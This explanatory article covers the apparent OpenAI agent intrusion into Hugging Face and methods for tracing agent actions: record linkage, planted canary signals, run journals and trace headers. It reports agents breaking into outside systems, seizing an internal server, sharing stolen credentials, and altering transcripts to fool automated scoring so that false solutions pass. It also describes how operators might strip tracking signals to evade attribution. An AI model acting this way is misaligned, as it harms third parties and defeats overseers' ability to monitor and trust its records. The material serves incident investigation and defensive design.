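| 16–17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
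| 19–20 | Investigates an alert on its own servers, finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own research servers, not Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual account activity on those servers, which agents in later test runs were attacking. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. OpenAI had run the agents responsible and held their transcripts, but had not connected them with news of the intrusion.

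OpenAI also had earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff advised there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring of models' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing about the incident, which makes it easier to catch.

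### The traces that matched

Between 9 and 13 July, the agents stored files in one account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI and identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

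A credential is useful for matching because it is usually a long random string, which two organisations are very unlikely to hold by coincidence. But a match does not prove that there was only one attacker. The agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. If the two matching credentials were among those, two unrelated attackers might have used them. OpenAI's report appropriately says only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

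Hugging Face reported that its investigation had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account, which made the case much stronger. The server name pointed to OpenAI, and an unrelated attacker would have had no obvious reason to use both that server and that account. The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 9 to 13 July, the same days on which the agents used the account. The matching dates alone would have been weak evidence, because a large platform can expect several attackers in any given week.

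The two companies had already been in contact on 17 July. OpenAI was then a customer worried about its own data, and had no list of credentials or accounts to compare. Its report does not say whether Hugging Face had seen the server name by then. If Hugging Face had, it might have made the connection three days sooner by asking OpenAI about the name.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already described the main effects. Someone had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. All it could say about the source was that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents", it wrote, and it considered both a commercial model with bypassed safeguards and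 an openly available one.

Hugging Face published a much fuller forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents had worked from an outside machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that machine, then matched them with its server logs. A service provider rarely obtains any of the other side's logs. Without them, Hugging Face would have had a record of the effects on its own systems but few of the commands that led to them.

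Hugging Face first tried to analyze these logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, which it ran on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

Even so, Hugging Face's view of the agents' side was incomplete. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", although the first disclosure had mentioned a swarm of short-lived machines. OpenAI's transcripts show that about 700 separate agents took part. Many worked through the same outside machine and used credentials that others had found, so to Hugging Face they could easily look like a single persistent intruder.

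The two sides' evidence also suggests different motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack similarly. The outside investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the test would score their answers. Many were already convinced that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs, because an agent downloading test material leaves the same trace whichever motive it has. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of motive, though not conclusive.

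OpenAI could reconstruct the attack in detail, including code that agents ran on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and four private code repositories that they downloaded. But it had to rely on Hugging Face for the state of the systems afterwards. Hugging Face could check its public models and software packages for tampering, and it determined that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests.

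Hugging Face's published reconstruction starts on 9 July, but OpenAI's records also include an earlier incident. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work found six Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. In Hugging Face's logs, the May requests would probably have looked like they came from the six users.

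The two companies' records also differ on when the July activity began. Hugging Face's first recovered action came six hours before the first command that OpenAI confirms its agents ran on the outside machine. This is probably because Hugging Face's total includes ordinary submissions to a program on that machine, while OpenAI's entry marks when an agent first ran its own code there.

### One credential for many runs

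Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it still had to find out which ones. Its test machines could not contact public software registries directly, so they fetched packages through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. By design, many of the machines logged in with the same credential.

The server's log therefore had the same account name on line after line, as the payment company's log does for the lamp shop. The lamp shop's investigator might have a dozen refunds to consider, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July.

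By then OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs because agents had used it to gain control of the server. This security change did little to help trace requests to runs. Agents could still use parts of the server anonymously, and investigators can learn even less from an anonymous request than from one made through a shared account. They have only indirect evidence, such as the request's content, its time, and the test machine's network address. The address helps only if OpenAI also recorded which run was using that machine at the time.

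The agents sent many of their outside requests through this same server. Its name was one of the traces that led Hugging Face and OpenAI to each other on 20 July. The name was good evidence of who operated the agents, but it could not show which run had made a request, because it would have been the same for any run.

OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its controls were meant to address. Giving each run its own credential would have been a simple improvement, since the server would then have logged a different name for each run. But these agents passed credentials to one another, so a credential issued to one run might have appeared in requests from fifty. An investigator would know which run had received the credential, but would need other evidence to establish which run sent each request.

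### The METR and Redwood investigation

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt had to do this kind of matching without a shared identifier. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

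The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' full reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an OpenAI server. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

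To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93. They could attribute six more to a particular agent but not to a recorded action, and they could not trace the last one. From this they estimate that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts have missing parts.

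An earlier version of the same check showed that many transcripts were missing. On the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled messages and could find the author of only three of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI later found six of those 15 with a more detailed search, and estimated from a larger sample that the first set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The gap became visible because the messages were a separate record of some of the same events. Nobody could have measured it by reading the 285 transcripts more carefully.

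The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no time for each action. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore looked for steps where an agent had happened to see the correct time, such as when it asked its computer for the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 140, the method would put step 120 at 14:05. But if the agent had spent eight of those ten minutes waiting at step 110, step 120 would have happened at about 14:09.

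The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The investigators acknowledge that these figures probably understate the error, because known times tend to occur close together. Where known times were sparse, and near the start or end of a transcript, estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

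Times that might be wrong by a minute in either direction are accurate enough to put the main events in order, but not to match individual actions to lines in a busy log. Hugging Face recovered an average of nearly three actions a minute, so each time leaves about five candidates on average, and many more at the height of the attack. Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's data, so they linked transcripts to messages, not to the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered.

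### Altered and missing entries

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were partly inaccurate because agents had altered what was recorded. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to mislead the automated scoring, not human readers. The investigators looked for subtler alterations and found none, but could not rule them out because a successful one would be hard to see in the transcript itself.

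OpenAI's report appears to contradict the investigators' finding, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its scoring systems and monitors read. Both could be true if those systems read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report establishes that they did. The investigators had at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of changes, so their finding is safer to rely on for the transcripts themselves. If OpenAI has an unaffected record, comparing it with the transcripts would show exactly what the agents changed.

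Other parts of the transcripts were missing because, when the software around an agent reset its working environment, some of its recent history could disappear from both the transcript and the model's memory. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap. The same agent sent both, and in its later reasoning it mentioned finding messages that it had written but did not remember sending. Anyone with only the transcript would have concluded that the agent never sent them.

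An investigator therefore needs an independent record as well as the transcript, even when the operator is honest and has kept everything. The lamp shop's transcript was accurate but incomplete, whereas here some entries were wrong. A closer reading, or a review by a second model, would not reliably reveal the errors.

A second copy of the record is useful only if the agents can't change it too, so it matters where the copy is made and kept. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held them. The investigators found attempts to delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, but could not be certain. A service provider's log is usually a better check, because ordinary customers can't edit it. At Hugging Face, however, agents had gained administrator-level access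 to some of the systems, so an investigator would want to confirm that the logs were stored outside those systems.

### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server then, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face occurred then. Fortune (2026) drew attention to this narrow window in its account of the two reports. The investigation did not cover the agents' behaviour in training since May, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that led to the alert on 19 July, or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

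Those dates are reasonable for an account of the attack itself, but much less so for examining how the models came to behave like this or whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the warnings in June. OpenAI's report covers both questions, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators eventually got a nearly complete set of transcripts for the period and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use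 it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of replay that Anthropic used to test its explanation of the package incident.

The original plan was a visit of about two days. OpenAI at first said collecting the broader set of transcripts would take much longer, and the investigators agreed to continue with the smaller set as long as they could describe its limits. OpenAI later assembled most of what they had asked for and invited them back. They discovered the altered transcripts only on this third visit, so a report written after the first would have missed one of the most important findings. The investigators praise OpenAI's openness and say the additional data greatly improved their work.

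The strongest objection, raised by some readers, is that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI had so much control over the report's text and over any future access. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

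They also acknowledge that some of their editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their substantive claims. There is no particular reason to doubt them, and several of their findings are embarrassing for OpenAI. But outsiders can't repeat the test with the 100 messages, because the transcripts are not public.

The investigators were at least as concerned about their own methods. Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The Sol agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators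 did not catch Sol lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had lied.

Two of the best-known numbers, the 700 attackers and the 96 altered transcripts, came from automated searches by Sol. The investigators think the count of altered transcripts is probably too low, because the search missed an alteration they knew about from other evidence. A rough count is enough to establish that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular run did.

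Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to allow any of this. General rules on access for investigators would make such inquiries less dependent on the company's goodwill. Outsiders found more evidence without anyone's permission, because the agents had stored some of their results in public repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, is based only on public information and describes agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about the test they were taking.

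## Matching records that share no identifier

Wijk and colleagues could look for the action behind each message because they had the message itself. An investigator comparing a transcript with an outside service's log usually has only the time of a request, its endpoint (the address in an API that handles one type of request), its size, and perhaps the network it came from. Unrelated requests can match on all of these, so the investigator needs to know how often an apparent match is a coincidence.

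The problem also arises inside companies that give every request an identifier. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a video platform that runs on thousands of small programs passing requests to one another. Each request's identifier should travel with it throughout, but in a snapshot from July 2025, 673 of 1,133 programs lost it somewhere. This can happen when one program puts a task in a queue and another picks it up without the identifier. The task still runs, so ordinary tests pass, but the records no longer connect the task to the request that caused it. Incident investigators then have to rely on weaker evidence, such as logs and source code.

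### How much an agreement is worth

The usual method for matching records that share no identifier comes from statisticians linking records about people. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) describes how to decide whether records in two files refer to the same person when either file may contain misspelt names, old addresses and missing entries.

For each field, the method uses the probability m that the field agrees when both records describe the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the record-linkage program Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. If two records of the same person agree on date of birth 98% of the time, m is 0.98. If people's birth dates span about 30 years, there are roughly 10,000 possible dates, so u is about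 0.0001.

A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) points to the pair's score, where m is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong together and u is the probability that it agrees when they don't. Each point doubles the odds that the records belong together. Agreement on date of birth adds about 13 points, while agreement on sex adds only about one, because half of all unrelated pairs agree on it. Agreement on a rare surname adds more points than agreement on a common one. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing.

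The starting score is the base-2 logarithm of the odds of a match before anyone compares the fields. It also matters, because most pairs of records in two large files are unrelated. A final score of 0 means a 50% chance of a match, and a score of 7 means about 99%.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links pairs of records that score above an upper cut-off, rejects pairs that score below a lower one, and leaves the rest for people to check. They proved that, for given rates of false links and missed links, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided.

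### Fifty requests a second

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 50 requests a second from one cloud company's network, and an investigator wants to find the log entry for one call in a transcript. The two clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, so the investigator has to search a four-second window containing 200 unrelated requests. If one in 1,000 unrelated requests has the same endpoint and size as the call, the investigator should expect 0.2 false matches. If the clocks may differ by up to a minute in either direction, the window contains 6,000 unrelated requests and about six false matches.

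| | Clocks within 2 seconds | Clocks within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests in the window | 200 | 6,000 |
| Expected false matches | 0.2 | 6 |
| Starting score | −7.6 | −12.6 |
| Points for matching endpoint and size | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| Total score | +2.3 | −2.6 |
| Chance that a matching entry is the right one | 83% | 14% |

These figures assume that the request reached the service and that the right entry always agrees on endpoint and size, so that m is 1. Those two fields provide the same evidence in both columns, so the columns differ only because of the clocks. An investigator can often narrow the window by finding a few pairs of records that certainly match and measuring the gap between the two timestamps in each pair.

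Another field can make up for a bad clock. Suppose the transcript and the log both record the size of the reply, and the sizes agree for 95% of true pairs and 1% of unrelated ones. Agreement adds 6.6 points, which raises the 14% to 94%. Disagreement subtracts 4.3 points, which lowers the 83% to about 20%.

The time window is a form of what Fellegi and Sunter call blocking. Two files of 100,000 records each give 10 billion possible pairs, so Fellegi and Sunter suggest comparing only records in the same block, such as those with similar-sounding surnames. But blocking rejects all other pairs without comparing them. If one clock was five minutes slow, a four-second window would exclude the right entry, and an unrelated entry inside the window could easily be mistaken for it.

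*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out that the original method, which scores pairs one at a time, often links one record to several others. Considering all the entries in the window together helps if the investigator is sure that the request reached the service and that its entry would match, because a lone match must then be the right one. After a timeout like the lamp shop's, nobody can be sure the request arrived. If it was equally likely to have arrived or not, a lone match in the four-second window is a coincidence one time in six. Allowing only one entry for each call isn't safe either, because after an automatic retry several entries are genuine.

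Timing can be enough to match records in favourable conditions. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reconstructs the paths of requests through a company's internal services by statistical analysis of timing, with an accuracy of about 90%. That is good enough to find a slow service, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whose agent deleted a customer's records, particularly since an investigator working across two organisations can rarely observe the traffic as completely.

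### Agents that do the same thing at the same time

Adding up the points is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that among unrelated pairs, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Fields in request logs often aren't independent. For example, the figure of one in 1,000 might come from assuming that one in 50 requests goes to the endpoint and one in 20 has the right size, then multiplying the two rates. But if nearly every request to that endpoint has that size, the true rate is close to one in 50, and the four-second window contains about four false matches instead of 0.2.

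Fellegi and Sunter avoid this error by treating related fields, such as the parts of an address, as a single field. Here the investigator would count how many log entries agree on both endpoint and size, which is easy to do.

Matching records is much harder when many agents have the same task. The agents that queried the US Department of Education's website, for example, were apparently working on a single test question. Such agents tend to send the same queries to the same pages at about the same time. If 20 other runs send an identical request within the window, 21 entries match, and each has less than a 5% chance of belonging to the run under investigation. A calculation based on the service's ordinary traffic would still put that chance at 83%.

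Such a pattern can still point to the task or the operator, as it did in the urlquery scans, but not to one run.

Fellegi and Sunter warned that dependence between fields could seriously distort the estimated probabilities. They still believed the linking itself was "quite robust" if the files contained enough identifying information. That is reasonable for files with names, birth dates and addresses, but service logs often have nothing comparable. *Analysis of Linked Files* lists later versions of the method that allow for dependence between fields or learn from manual checks. These should help with dependent fields such as endpoint and size, but they can't distinguish between 21 entries that match in every recorded field.

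### Planting a signal for the model provider to find

If the agent is still active, somebody can supply the missing identifier. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Who Owns This Agent?*, for cases where people can observe a harmful agent but can't tell which customer account is behind it. An authorised party puts distinctive content in front of the agent. That content then normally reaches the model provider's log, next to the account. The protocol has four steps:

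1. The authority chooses one or more signals, which the paper calls canaries, and places them in content that the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict which page, person or machine the agent will visit next and leave the signals there.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content. It sends each participating model provider the signals and a narrow time window around that moment, with some allowance for delays and clock differences.
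3. The provider checks the sessions that were active in the window and counts how many of the signals each one contains. The authority does not see unrelated sessions.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that reach a set threshold. It can act against an account itself or pass the candidates on for investigation or legal process.

The simplest signal is a random code presented as, say, a reference number. Chocron and colleagues planted such codes in conversations and in the responses of test servers, and an exact search found every one when the operator did not filter what the agent read. On web pages, the main risk was that ordinary processing would remove the code before it reached the model. Well-placed visible codes survived more than 60% of the time even when a language model extracted the page's content.

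The authority may not need to plant anything, because any passage the agent read will work if it is long enough and unique within the window. A service that keeps copies of its own replies could try this afterward, provided the model provider hasn't yet deleted its log.

A malicious operator can defeat a random code by paraphrasing all incoming text. For that case, Chocron and colleagues use signals in the content's meaning or style, such as a caller's anger or the purpose of a web page. Each signal occurs in many innocent sessions, so the authority draws a secret combination from a list of about 30 signals, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of the signals in it.

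They tested this on synthetic customer conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent attempting 15 hacking exercises. In the table, the authority has planted five signals. "Rephrased" means the operator reworded everything without knowing the list of possible signals. "Targeted" means the operator knew the list, but not which five signals the authority had chosen, and altered every listed property it found.

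| | Signals required | Found, no evasion | Found, rephrased | Found, targeted | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column shows the main weakness, for the same reason as in the example with 50 requests a second. If 10,000 conversations are active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong candidates alongside the right one. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a match on these signals adds about six points to a score that starts at −13. A random code like those used in the tests has 122 random bits, so a chance match is practically impossible.

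Stricter settings reduce false matches. With nine signals in a conversation and six required for a match, only 0.2% of unmarked conversations matched, but the search found just 79% of the marked ones. Among 10,000 conversations, that would still leave about 20 wrong candidates. The ranking should put some of the likelier candidates first, but a provider that suspended every account on the list would mostly be suspending innocent customers. Chocron and colleagues want the provider to review matches before acting on them, which is essential at these error rates.

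They argue that removing the signals to evade detection also removes information the agent needs. The hacking agent solved 46% of its exercises normally, 27% when a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking code, and 9% when the filter specifically targeted planted codes. Targeted rewriting of conversations with nine signals roughly doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An operator could instead drop every session that might be marked, but under the stricter conversation settings this also discarded 84% of its ordinary conversations.

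The direction of these results is believable, but their size is uncertain. Some of the hacking results come from as few as 28 sessions. Planting the signals, with no evasion, moved the success rate to anywhere between 21% and 50%. The marked examples in the web and hacking tests were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have done well partly because it had more text.

The amount of computation the provider needs depends mainly on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In a benchmark with up to 13,000 documents, the time for an exact search grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching for meaning or style takes more computation, because the provider has to run a classifier on each session or reuse data it already computed for safety monitoring.

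The protocol doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines, because then no model provider has a log. It also can't find sessions that a provider has agreed not to retain. A match shows only that a session read the planted content. If the authority planted it in an ongoing scam conversation, the link to the harm is obvious, but if the authority left it on a server it expected the agent to visit, it still has to show that the visitor was the agent that caused the harm.

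### When one record has no partner

Any search of this kind leaves some entries unmatched. These can be informative, even if they look like poor data. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about coding agents in *Tracing the Messy Middle*. They want to record what usually disappears once the code is finished, such as failed attempts, switches to another model and abandoned sessions.

They propose a standard record for each request an agent makes to a model. It covers the request's time, size and status; which model the agent asked for and which one answered; the task; the session and developer; and any finished code that resulted. The information comes from two sources on the operator's side: the transcript on the developer's machine and a gateway that calls to the model may pass through. The transcript doesn't show which model answered, and the gateway doesn't record the session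 or task.

Hou and colleagues' prototype, Agent Token Manager, pairs an entry from each source when the times are close and the model names and token counts agree. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.) The rule is sensible because exact token counts are fairly distinctive, but they have not measured how often it makes mistakes. They say nobody should trust an analysis built on the joined records until someone has tested the rule on pairs whose true match is known.

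One of their tests shows how such a rule could fail. A routing policy redirected 60 requests from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the agent had requested, to MiniMax-M2.7. The transcript recorded the requested model, while the gateway recorded the model that answered. A join that compared those two names would reject all 60 genuine pairs. The proposed record has separate fields for the two models, so a join can compare the requested model on both sides instead.

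Over 93 days, the transcripts contained 6,775 requests from 51 sessions, but the gateway recorded only 91 of them. The other 6,684 (98.7%) were made while the agent was signed in with a subscription and did not go through the gateway. Hou and colleagues conclude that a missing gateway record "carries diagnostic meaning", because it can show that the agent took another route and not just that the join failed.

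How strongly an unmatched request suggests that it took another route depends on how common other routes are and how often the join misses a genuine pair. If the join misses one genuine pair in ten, those misses would account for only about nine of the nearly 6,700 unmatched requests in this deployment, and almost all the rest would have taken another route. At the same miss rate, in a company that sends 90% of its requests through the gateway, 100 of every 1,000 requests would take another route and the join would miss 90, so an unmatched request would be nearly as likely to be a matching error. Hou and colleagues studied one small group and don't present their percentages as typical, but this point doesn't depend on them.

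The same reasoning applies to a call that appears in a transcript but not in the outside service's log. The request may never have arrived, or it may have come through an intermediary such as urlquery, under a different account, or at a time outside the search window. A gap in the operator's own records can be more serious. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents worked from a rented outside machine, so a gateway at OpenAI could have recorded at most their commands to that machine, not the requests it sent on to Hugging Face. An investigator who finds such requests in a service's log but no match in the gateway's records should consider whether an agent has got around the operator's controls.

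Results can be missing for harmless reasons too. A coding session may produce finished code hours after its last request, so at first an abandoned session looks the same as one whose code has not yet appeared. Hou and colleagues suggest waiting for a set period before counting a session as abandoned, or having the agent report that it has given up.

Dang and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity at the video platform. They examined 1,088 internal calls with no visible origin and found that only 15.6% had lost the identifier of a user's request. More than half had never come from a user's request or were separate from it by design. To tell these cases apart, their system replays requests and compares the resulting calls with those the program makes when idle. An investigator can likewise repeat an agent's harmless lookup and see what appears in the service log. To repeat a refund or a deletion,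 the investigator would need the service to offer a test environment.

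## Run journals and call records joined by shared identifiers

An operator and a service provider can avoid most of this guesswork by both recording the same value when a call happens. If the value is random, false matches almost never occur.

The operator's software keeps a run journal, which lists every outside call a run makes and how far each call got. The service provider keeps a call record, a short entry for each call it handles. Engineers developed most of these parts for other purposes, mainly payment systems and performance monitoring. The case for combining them rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Jarmak recommends a record much like the run journal but cites no controlled study comparing it with ordinary transcripts.

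### What each record contains

The journal starts with a few lines about the run as a whole. For the lamp shop's run, they might be:

```
run          208
parent run   none
operator     lamp-shop
model        support-model, version 3
task         5531: staff request, one refund of $40.00 on order 4417
credential   token issued for run 208
```

If run 208 were a sub-agent's run, the parent line would give the number of the run that started it. The task line records who asked for what, and it should be specific enough for an investigator to count the actions requested. "One refund of $40" is much more useful than "handle the complaint". The shop's software uses the credential to identify itself to the payment company.

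Below these lines, the harness adds an entry for each outside call before it sends the request. Each entry has the call's identifier, service, operation, and current state, along with its arguments or a digest (a short fixed-length value computed from them). The harness should write these entries itself, because a model can leave out a call or describe it wrongly.

The payment company's call record for the first refund might be:

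```
request number   70118
account          lamp-shop, token for run 208
received         run 208, call 1
time             10:02:14
outcome          completed
created          refund 3301
```

The company fills in the account from the credential it has checked, and the outcome from its own system. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) likewise want services to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. But the company fills in the "received" line by copying whatever identifiers came with the request.

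The created object's number is useful because complaints usually start with it. If a customer asks about refund 3301, the payment company can find request 70118, and the shop can then find run 208.

### The gap between sending and saving

Jarmak gives an example in which an agent's software asks a ticket service to create a support ticket. The service creates ticket 8421, but the software crashes before it saves the reply. When the software restarts, it has no record of the ticket.

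A crash can cause a mismatch between the journal and the service's records whether the software writes the journal entry before or after the call. If it writes the entry afterward, a crash can leave an external effect with no entry, so the investigator has no identifier to look up. An entry written beforehand may describe a request that was never sent, but this does little harm because the investigator can look up its identifier at the service and find nothing.

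The journal therefore gives each call a state, which the harness updates as it learns more:

| Last state in the journal | What is certain | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The software was about to make the call | Whether the request went out |
| Sent | The request left the operator's software | Whether the service received it and acted on it |
| Acknowledged | The service received the request | Whether it acted, since it may have put the request in a queue |
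| Effect known | The service has reported what it did | Whether a restarted run would find the result or repeat the call |
| Result saved | The result is stored where a restarted run will find it | Nothing more about this call, if the service's report was correct |

A call has reached at least its recorded state and may have gone further. If the software crashes just after sending a request, the journal may still list the call as "intended", so an investigator has to assume that any such call may have been sent. In Jarmak's example, the call stops at "sent". Once someone finds ticket 8421 at the service, the call moves to "effect known", but the result is still not saved.

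The "intended" entry must also be in permanent storage before the request is sent. Jarmak warns that if software holds its records in memory and writes them in batches, a crash can erase the events needed to explain the crash. Writing each entry immediately adds a small delay to every call, which Jarmak would accept only for work that is expensive, slow, externally visible or impossible to reproduce. For tracing external effects, the calls recorded this way should include web searches, because a search can disclose a customer's name even though it changes nothing.

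In the lamp shop's journal, the entry for the first refund would stop at "sent", and the harness could block another refund until someone had established what happened to the first. Jarmak tested a similar rule by killing a program after it had requested a merge from a code host but before it had recorded the result. The unguarded version requested the merge again and reported success. The guarded version requested it only once, raised an alert and marked the job as failed. Someone still has to deal with the alert, and because this was a demonstration on her own system, it doesn't show how often the rule helps.

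### How identifiers travel

The usual way to send an identifier with a web request is a header, a line of text that accompanies the request but is not part of its content. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines one called traceparent:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Value in the example | Meaning in the standard | Use for an agent |
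|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Version of the format | The same |
| Trace identifier | 0af7…319c | The whole chain of related requests | The run and its sub-agents |
| Parent identifier | b7ad…3331 | This request, as the caller knows it | One outside call |
| Flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request | The same |

The standard is mainly meant to help engineers find slow or broken parts of a system, but its identifiers can also be used for runs and calls. A sub-agent keeps its parent's trace identifier, so one search finds all the calls made for a task, and each call's parent identifier points to the journal of the run that made it. Tracing software that receives the header must include it in its own outgoing requests, although it may change the parent identifier. If the payment company contacts a bank, the bank can receive the same trace identifier.

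A match on this identifier is much stronger evidence than a match on time or size. According to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring data, a draft of the standard's next version lets a sender declare that at least 56 bits of the identifier are random. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, agreement on those bits adds 56 points, compared with 10 for a matching endpoint and size. Even with clocks a minute apart, the chance that the match is a coincidence would be less than one in a trillion, though someone could still have copied the identifier.

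Performance monitoring doesn't need every request, so many systems keep only a sample. If the operator and the service each kept a random one in 100, only one call in 10,000 would appear in both sets of records. The flag in the header is meant to prevent this by indicating which requests the caller has recorded. But W3C treats it as a recommendation, partly because a caller could abuse it. If a service obeyed the flag, an agent could switch off the record of its requests. The journal and the call record should therefore cover every call that can have an external effect, whatever the flag's value.

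OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give common names to details in the operator's own records, including the agent and its version, the conversation, the model requested and the model used. An investigator can then search logs from different agent software without translating between them. Jarmak would start with these names and add documented fields for missing details, such as the identifier of an external effect and whether the result has been saved.

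According to the database company Greptime (2026), the conventions were still in development in May 2026, and every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 had changed them. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, so a search across older and newer logs has to use both names.

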